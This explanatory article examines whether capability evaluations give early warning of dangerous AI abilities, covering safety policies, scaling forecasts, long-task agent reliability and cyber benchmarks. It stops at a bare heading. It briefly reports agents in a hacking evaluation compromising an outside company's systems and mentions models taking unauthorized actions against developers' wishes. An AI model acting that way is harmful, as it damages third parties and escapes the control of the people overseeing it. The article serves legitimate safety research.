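# Do capability tests give early warning of dangerous jumps in AI ability?

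## What it would mean for a capability test to give early warning

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when it tries. It doesn't measure what the model tends to do on its own or what its safeguards let a user get out of it. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run capability evaluations on hacking, long programming tasks and biology, and some governments run their own, partly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm before anyone uses it that way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, compares the written safety policies of twelve developers. Most of these policies describe dangerous levels of ability, and the developers check test results against those levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

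It is harder to say when such a test has given a warning. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated computer network that was meant to stay difficult, but AI models beat it the first time AISI used it. Another AISI network, Cooling Tower, stayed useful for longer. No model had completed it until AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI could therefore tell roughly when models became able to complete Cooling Tower, but it couldn't do the same for the first network because it had no earlier failures to compare with.

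Whether a pass like this gives early warning depends on which ability one is worried about. Cooling Tower is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line) must carry out a whole attack. AISI built its ranges to resemble small, undefended company networks that the attacker has already entered. The pass shows that the ability to attack networks of that kind has already arrived. It may also be an early warning of the ability to attack a well-defended company, provided that models gain the easier ability first.

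### The basic terms

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the dangerous ability, or the harm, arrives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the maker of ChatGPT uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, gives two signs that AI's ability to improve AI has reached the most dangerous level. The first is an agent that does research better than any human, which OpenAI labels a leading indicator. The second is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has already lasted months by the time the sign is confirmed.

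A capability jump is a gain from one model to the next that is clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend. Two scores can't establish a jump, however far apart they are, because there is no earlier trend to compare the gain with.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools they had before. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Because these baselines stay fixed in the past, uplift accumulates over model generations, and a new model can count as dangerous even if it adds little to what last year's model offered. Both companies can take rival models into account later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.

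Finally, notice is the time between a usable warning and the ability's arrival, public release, or misuse. These events can be months apart, so a claim about notice means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

### What people mean by "early warning"

Someone who says a test gives early warning may mean that scores on an easier test rise before the dangerous ability appears, that testers can predict the next score, or that the warning leaves time to act. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

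An easier test can give early warning only if abilities arrive in a reasonably stable order and the test can register the change. It gives no warning if every model scores zero until the dangerous ability appears, or if every model already passes. The ranges provide a little evidence for an order. In the round of tests in which Mythos Preview first completed Cooling Tower, it also solved another range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10, and AISI had seen no model other than Mythos Preview complete Cooling Tower. That fits the idea that models succeed on the easier range first, but it covers only two models and two networks, and it doesn't show how long the gap between the two successes would be.

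Knowing the order in which abilities appear does not tell testers how far off the dangerous one is. For that, they must predict scores that no model has yet achieved. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a test should give warning while the dangerous ability would still take about six times as much effective training compute to reach (compute adjusted for better algorithms). A year later, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. That reasoning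 is sound as long as improvement stays smooth, but rough estimates fail if abilities jump, which is when the buffer is needed.

From early on, the stated goal of capability tests was to give developers time to act. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to run its tests often enough "that we have notice before that threshold is reached". How much notice is enough depends on what has to be done in that time, such as securing the model's files against theft or building filters that block dangerous requests. The first version of the framework also covered models that set off the tests before the safeguards were ready. In that case, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

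A developer can therefore create some of its own warning time by delaying release. If a model turns out more capable than expected, the company can wait before releasing it, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when it delayed parts of the development and release of a model called Astra. But waiting doesn't address the risks of having the model inside the company, or the risks from other developers' models. No single developer controls when a comparable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, will become available. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and its later measurements showed a narrower gap. AISI cautioned that the later result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. For a hospital that has to repair its software, the time until a comparable model is free to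 download may matter more than when a laboratory first measured the ability.

OpenAI's warning of December 2025 was an early warning in some of these senses but not others. The company said that its coming models could reach its "High" level of hacking ability. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's models had gone from 27% in August to 76% in November on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles where a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI expected the rise to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. That is a sensible way to plan when scores are rising but it is unclear which model will reach the threshold. In February 2026 the company deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, so the public had about two months'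 notice of release. The capture-the-flag scores had served as a leading indicator, and OpenAI could give the warning without an exact prediction.

### From a score to harm

A warning about test scores is weaker than a warning about harm, because a high score leads to harm only if several other things are also true. Suppose a model does very well on a hacking test. Serious harm follows only if the score reflects a real ability, an attacker obtains and uses that ability, and the attack gets past the defenses against it. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. If, to use invented figures, each step followed from the one before in four cases out of five, a high score would lead to harm in about half of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

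A test score can understate a model's ability if the testers fall short at elicitation, the effort to bring out everything the model can do. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A score can also overstate ability, for instance if the model saw the answers in its training data. Even an accurate score may not measure the ability that matters in real use. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. Finishing such a range shows that a model can chain together the steps of a long attack, which is a considerable ability, but not whether it could do so unnoticed.

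To misuse a model's dangerous ability, an attacker must have access to the model, get past its refusals and the company's monitoring, and do better with it than without it. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model provide evidence on the last condition, and investigations of actual misuse provide evidence on all of them. A model can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents running a hacking evaluation compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, so the damage began during the test meant to measure the danger. OpenAI now plans for both malicious users and models that take unauthorized actions.

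How much harm a model's use causes depends heavily on the defenders. Google DeepMind uses this argument to explain why it recommends only moderately strict protection for the files of a model that is dangerous in cybersecurity. It says that even if a well-resourced state stole the model, automated defence and social adaptation could absorb part of the effect, and that stricter protection would hold back innovation too much. Test scores are of little use in judging whether this argument is right. That would require counts of attacks, records of how fast organisations repair flaws, and estimates of damage.

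Data from the end of the chain is closest to what people fear, but OpenAI gives a reason not to wait for it in its criteria for choosing which abilities to track. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate once it occurs, or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Data on such harms would come too late to prevent the first case. Tests at the beginning of the chain come early enough but prove less, and developers' policies try to manage that tradeoff.

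### How the idea entered company policy

The idea is only a few years old. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for a model's tendency to use them harmfully. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, it was the first company framework of its kind, and such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of whether a model helps people create biological threats. At the end of that year the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire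 Capabilities for AI*, which proposed specific abilities whose arrival should trigger specific precautions.

OpenAI's policy, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity OpenAI counts a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Two things would qualify: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

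- Without human intervention, it can find flaws unknown to the software's maintainers and build working exploits for them (zero-day exploits), at every level of severity and in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what those safeguards should be.

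No test measures "many hardened real-world critical systems" directly, so OpenAI relies on stand-ins. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have crossed the real threshold. Slower investigations by experts can follow. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews all the evidence and recommends a course of action to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. OpenAI wants its tests to produce few false alarms (high precision) and few misses (high recall). When a stand-in doesn't match the real ability, lowering the indicative threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a system looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

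OpenAI was still using the same two Critical conditions in September 2026, when it placed Astra at that level based on both benchmark scores and expert assessments. It did so although it had said two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework and that it would revise the framework.

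Google DeepMind builds in the warning more explicitly. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, the main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cybersecurity level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. "Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to a critical level. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level. Crossing it suggests that a successor model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

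Google DeepMind does not quantify "marginally", and the right margin depends on how fast models improve between assessments. The company can test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is shrinking what it calls its safety buffer. It can also move the threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable. An alert may therefore lead to new safeguards or to a new alert threshold. The April version also introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, but included none for cybersecurity.

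The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has a similar pair of lines, with yellow lines for early warning indicators and red lines for intolerable thresholds. A model below the yellow line can be deployed routinely with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model passes the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

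Anthropic has moved furthest from the idea of a test result that automatically triggers a response. It rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by late May. The policy now centres on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports, which estimate the risk from all the models the company has deployed. It still has thresholds, including one for novel chemical and biological weapons, which version 3.3 revised, and one for AI research. A model crosses the research threshold if it compresses two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Google DeepMind has a comparable level for AI that has already sped up AI development substantially. Both are lagging indicators in OpenAI's sense, so a company needs some other measurement for early warning.

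Anthropic's own reports suggest how hard that is. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company did not want to rely on those judgements alone, and had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

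## Why abilities can appear suddenly: the theory

Anthropic's early reliance on rough estimates made sense only if models improve smoothly, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they do. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It is well established that the average error on that task, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Researchers call such curves scaling laws. But they can't use a scaling law for loss to tell when a model will be able to add two numbers or break into a computer.

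Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases where an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Scores for another family, LaMDA, rose in the same way at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, but a much larger model, PaLM, later beat chance without the design change they had suggested.

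Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring produces much of the effect. An arithmetic test usually gives a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, its chance of a point is roughly p^L. This stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even if p rises steadily. When they rescored the same GPT-3 answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual. They also tested the small models on more questions and found that they performed above chance even under the strict scoring, which the original tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

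Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they had found the loss improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because sudden gains also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a tiny shift in probability can change which option the model picks. For the LaMDA models, the leaps disappeared under a score that gives credit for the probability placed on the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the published examples might be an effect of the scoring, and did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

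A smooth measure gives early warning only if someone tracks it before the ability appears and knows what value corresponds to danger. Wei and colleagues could see the loss falling on their six tasks but still couldn't tell at what model size the scores would rise.

Later work found sudden gains that gentler scoring doesn't remove. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, with few in between. The chance of landing in the successful group changed gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups still appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of right and wrong answers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise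 Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the point in training when a model learns which earlier words to attend to for a task. Those experiments used models of at most 410 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of this randomness remains in frontier models. If it does remain, it makes forecasting harder, because a developer usually trains its largest model only once.

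### Predicting test scores from smaller models

A score that gives partial credit can remove a sudden leap without making the result predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the probability a model gave to the text of the right answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. But a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers offered, which shift as models grow. Taking these into account reduced the share of questions with such a close relationship to 40%, and marking each answer simply right or wrong lowered it further. Giving credit for probability, which had removed the leaps in 2023, did not restore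 the close relationship.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction, or rose suddenly. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trend. Scores on a test of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Lourie and colleagues blamed current practice and thought better techniques might solve the problem.

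Techniques have improved since. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a study from Apple, reports that accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple curve as training compute increases, if developers keep the ratio of training data to model size fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that learns from the score histories of other models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

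The hardest case for a forecaster is a test on which every small model scores near zero, since there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from such models by giving them part of the solution. One version of the method shows the model the opening portion of a worked answer, and another shows the whole answer with some words hidden. With enough help even weak models score above zero, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. More help also has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit a single S-shaped curve to the sum

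β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the model's scale (the logarithm of its compute or parameter count), H is the amount of help, and the βs are numbers estimated from the small models. Setting H to zero and C to the scale of a larger model gives a forecast of its score without help.

In their most detailed experiment, small models with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute were enough to predict its score of 25.9% on school maths problems to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests of maths and expert knowledge, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

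Van Adrichem and colleagues say one use for such forecasts is to anticipate dangerous abilities. So far they have tested the method only on maths and exam questions, and only within families of similarly trained models. They hope it can later be extended to long tasks for agents. The method also generally needs a correct solution in advance, which limits it to problems someone can already solve.

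### Long tasks and small errors

The p^L argument matters more for agents than for arithmetic, because a cyberattack or a large programming job can take many steps. If an agent must get all 32 steps of a task right, and succeeds at each independently with probability p, its chance of finishing is p^32.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
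|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When the agent's success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, it gets more than twice as far, but a test that counts only complete successes would probably record none in ten attempts at either level. When the rate rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of finishing all 32 steps goes from 3% to 72%. A score that gives partial credit therefore rises earlier and can serve as a leading indicator. But the harm can still arrive suddenly if an attack does damage only when all 32 steps succeed. Defenders would see almost no damage while the agent improved from 4 steps to 9, and then most attacks would succeed once the rate reached 99%.

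*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper, argues that once accuracy per step is high, small improvements in it greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent's chance of finishing a task drops below half at 69 steps, compared with about 139 steps at 99.5%. A developer who looks only at short tasks would see an improvement of half a percentage point.

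Some evidence suggests that real agents behave roughly like this. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) analysed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, for which METR had timed human experts. The results fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human expert. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-hour one. The rule also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these lengths as 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks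 and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

Ord has since revised this. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that the failure rate probably falls during a task, so agents do better on very long tasks than the simple rule predicts. A good fit also doesn't prove that tasks are chains, because *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the data about as well by treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, similar to a chess rating.

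*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested independence more directly. It gave 19 models office-style software jobs, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. If failures were independent, the models' success rates on single subtasks would predict that they complete 41% of the 20-part chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap arose because the grader didn't check every intermediate result in a chain. But models that handled the early parts of a job also tended to handle the later ones. In 77% of the failed runs, the model did the work correctly and then delivered a faulty final answer, and nearly all of these runs came from two of the nine simulated environments. Long chains were harder mainly because they were more likely to include a part the model couldn't handle.

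Dependence between steps can also make success on long runs less likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. p^n is therefore only a baseline, and real results can lie well above or below it (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

Two departures from the baseline matter particularly for warning. The first is retrying. If an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps learns to notice each failure and try that step once more, with the same chance of success, it gets through 99% of steps (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), and its chance of finishing 32 of them rises from 3% to 72%. A test of isolated steps with one attempt each would miss this improvement, because the agent's first-try accuracy hasn't changed. An attacker may also be able to restart the whole task.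 At 95% per step, one attempt at a 32-step task succeeds 19% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 88% of the time, provided that the defenders don't react to the failures.

The second reason is that a task may have a single hard step. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first 31 steps but only 2% of the time at the last. It completes the whole task in 1.5% of attempts. If a new model raises the last step to 90%, the success rate on the whole task rises to 66%, while the average number of steps completed rises only from 26.5 to 27.2. The partial-credit score is high well before the ability becomes dangerous, but it doesn't help predict when that will happen. Only a separate test of the hard step would help, and testers would have to know in advance which step that is.

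### How likely repeated tests are to catch a dangerous model

Even a gradual rise in ability gives no warning if the tests are too weak to detect it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places all dangers on one scale, y, and assumes that testers can rank their tests by the level of danger each detects. It also assumes that a test can miss an ability an AI has but never detects one it lacks. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects, so it can't exceed the AI's true level.

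The central quantity is the test sensitivity, r(y), which describes how well the tests cover danger level y. If a model's true danger is Y, the probability that the testers' estimate is no higher than y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

This formula means that the testers underestimate the model that badly only if every test between y and Y misses. Bova and colleagues use it to calculate how far the estimate falls short on average, how likely the tests are to miss a threshold altogether, and how long detection takes once a model has crossed it. With constant sensitivity, the average shortfall settles at 1/r, so doubling the sensitivity halves it.

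Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and models whose danger rises by one unit per time step. Weak tests detect that the threshold has been crossed 1.5 steps late on average, and miss the crossing just under 10% of the time. Tests four times as sensitive cut the delay to 0.5 steps. They then suppose that the evaluators ran out of resources for harder tests, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The weak tests now miss the crossing about 40% of the time. (With a sensitivity of 0.5 between 5 and 6, the formula gives exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 0.41.) If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, even the strong tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

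Tests above the threshold matter so much because they can catch an AI model that the tests at the threshold missed, although they catch it late. In this theoretical model, no test can detect a crossing before it happens, and advance warning comes only from seeing the estimate rise toward the threshold.

This creates a conflict over where to spend money. If evaluators test only for dangers close to what current models can do, their underestimates accumulate, because each new set of tests starts from an estimate that was already too low. If they test only for the threshold, they see no trend before models reach it and may conclude that the danger isn't growing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They also find that starting late requires more spending in less time, with less knowledge of how fast danger is rising. In a simulation where competition between developers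 reduces investment in new tests, estimates are reassuringly accurate at first but fall far behind once models outgrow the early tests.

The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to real evaluations, but couldn't readily infer from the published results how sensitive those tests were. Real tests also produce false alarms. The advice to spread the budget seems sound to the extent that evaluators can't predict the next AI system's abilities, but nobody can yet use the formula to calculate how much warning a particular set of tests provides. The model also puts all dangers on one scale, which assumes that AI systems reach the lower levels before the higher ones.

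### Whether easier abilities come first

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) dispute that assumption in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argue that developers' safety policies assume that evaluators will see "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones, and that further scaling is safe as long as the precursors are absent. This approach works only if precursors exist, evaluators can measure them, and the gap before the dangerous ability appears is long enough to act in. Anthropic's "6x scaling buffer" was an attempt to specify such a gap.

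Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that testing for a precursor ability can fail to warn of a dangerous one. The gap between the two may be shorter than expected, so that both abilities arrive between one round of tests and the next. Or there may be no gap, for instance if a single underlying improvement produces both at once. That improvement can come without a new model. They cite a test of exploiting software flaws on which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time, until a new scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) raised its success rate to 71% on a first attempt. Failing to find a precursor is therefore also weak evidence that a model lacks it.

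The objection is less persuasive when the precursor is a necessary part of the dangerous ability. If an attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it, a model can't carry out the attack using that method until it can do both. But the full ability could follow too soon after the precursor for the warning to be useful. In the 32-step example, success per step could rise from 90% to 99% in a single generation of models. A model might also find another method that doesn't need the part the testers measured. There is even less reason to expect a warning from precursors that merely tend to accompany a dangerous ability, such as good marks on a knowledge exam.

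Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that evaluations can't reliably forecast the abilities of future models, and that more thorough testing of the current kind won't fix this. The work on hints suggests that this is too pessimistic about test scores within one family of models, since even results from models that score near zero can be used to predict a larger model's score. But that work doesn't address their point about breakthroughs, because a curve fitted to one training method is of little use for predicting what happens when a developer changes the method.

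A missing precursor matters more for some threats than for others. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough tests of a finished model could still catch a sudden ability in time to prevent misuse, but not necessarily in time to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes before release.

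## The tests: isolated hacking skills, complete attacks and agentic coding

An easier ability can give warning of a harder one only if testers measure the two separately. The first tests of AI hacking were multiple-choice questions, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a security company whose tests several leading AI developers use. These questions were a poor guide to hacking ability. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of more than 10,000 test items, showed that a model can know a lot about security without being able to attack or defend a system.

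Testers now mostly give the model a command line and a target. The model passes only if it achieves something they can check, such as retrieving a hidden string. The tests differ mainly in how much of an attack the model has to carry out.

### Isolated hacking skills

Capture-the-flag tasks cover the smallest part of an attack. *Cybench* (2024) has 40 of them, taken from four hacking competitions. To find the flag, the model types commands on a Linux computer, reading each output before deciding what to do next. *Cybench* measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in competition, which was almost 25 hours for the hardest task. In 2024, none of the eight models tested solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, unless the testers broke it into smaller steps. Most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded.

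The order was stable, at least among puzzles of one type, but it didn't show how fast models would move through it. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Cybench scores rise from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and scores rose steeply only in the second half of 2025.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI has 95 such tasks, which AISI sorts into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice task suits a person with less than a year's experience, while an expert task typically requires someone with more than ten years'. AISI runs each task five or ten times and averages the results. The model may read and write at most 2.5 million tokens in each attempt.

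The average success rate on apprentice tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert task. Anyone who waited for the average apprentice score to approach 100% before worrying about expert tasks would have waited too long.

Models also did well against people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live competitions, mostly by pasting the puzzles into ChatGPT or using OpenAI's coding tool. In one of the hardest contests of the year, it came 25th out of 368 active teams. The organisers had written new puzzles, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But Reworr and colleagues said that AI could not yet run a full operation on its own, because it still needed human guidance to chain exploits together.

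A high capture-the-flag score doesn't answer that question, because the puzzles leave out most of what an attack involves beyond a single break-in. The solver knows that there is a flaw and what to retrieve, and usually nobody defends the target. *PACEbench* criticises existing tests on similar grounds and adds targets that require several linked exploits or have defences in place.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

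Other tests use flaws in real software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes about fifteen hacking tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit (a working way to take advantage of the flaw), two skills that people often confuse.

CyberGym covers a step between the two. It contains 1,507 known flaws in real programs. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash. The crash counts only if it doesn't also happen in the repaired version, since otherwise the model may have hit a different flaw. A crash shows that a flaw is real, but it doesn't give an attacker control. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* lists three leading models that scored within five points of each other in the spring of 2026: Mythos Preview at 83.1%, GPT-5.5 at 81.8%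 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.8%. Epoch AI suspects that scores are already close to the practical maximum.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether the model can get that control. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes both tests and reports how Anthropic's models did on them. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed version and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It then earns credit for up to 16 abilities, ordered from reaching the flaw to running any code. A program checks each ability, and V8's standard defences stay on.

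ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. In the standard set-up, the target's security mitigations are switched off, and the model has two hours to run unauthorised code on the target and retrieve a secret string. An AI judge also checks that the model used the intended flaw. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that about 60–70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack.

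Both tests show a large gain within a few months. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded using the intended flaw on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. On ExploitBench, every model could at least reach or trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onward made any progress inside V8's defences. Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so on any flaw in the same set-up.

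ExploitBench's series of graded steps looks like it would give early warning, but the test appeared too late to do so. Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure its ability. Both new tests appeared in the following weeks, and the scores for older models come from running them on the tests afterwards. If ExploitBench had existed in February, it would have shown Opus 4.6 completing the first steps about two months before Mythos Preview's release. That would have been a useful sign, although one model's partial progress could not have shown how soon another would reach the top step.

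Scores on ExploitBench also soon reached the maximum. According to OpenAI figures repeated by the security vendor Penligent, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

Finding flaws is harder to test. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in source code on which models still had clear room to improve. Anthropic's SCONE-bench comes close. It uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The model has to find a flaw in each contract and exploit it in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues ran a version with 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. The score is the total amount stolen, so a single contract that holds a lot of money can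 raise it sharply, and a model that doubles its score hasn't necessarily become twice as good at finding flaws.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* goes further by testing models on current phones, databases and other real systems with their normal defences in place. The systems contain no planted flaws, and the model gets no hint about where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and found several zero-day flaws. The later *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Sol's total had risen by 15 although Irregular had added only 29 challenges. The new challenges may have suited Sol, or Irregular may have got better results from it on a second try. Either way, Sol's later score of 15% is a fairer comparison for Astra's 38% than its original 10%.

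### Complete attacks

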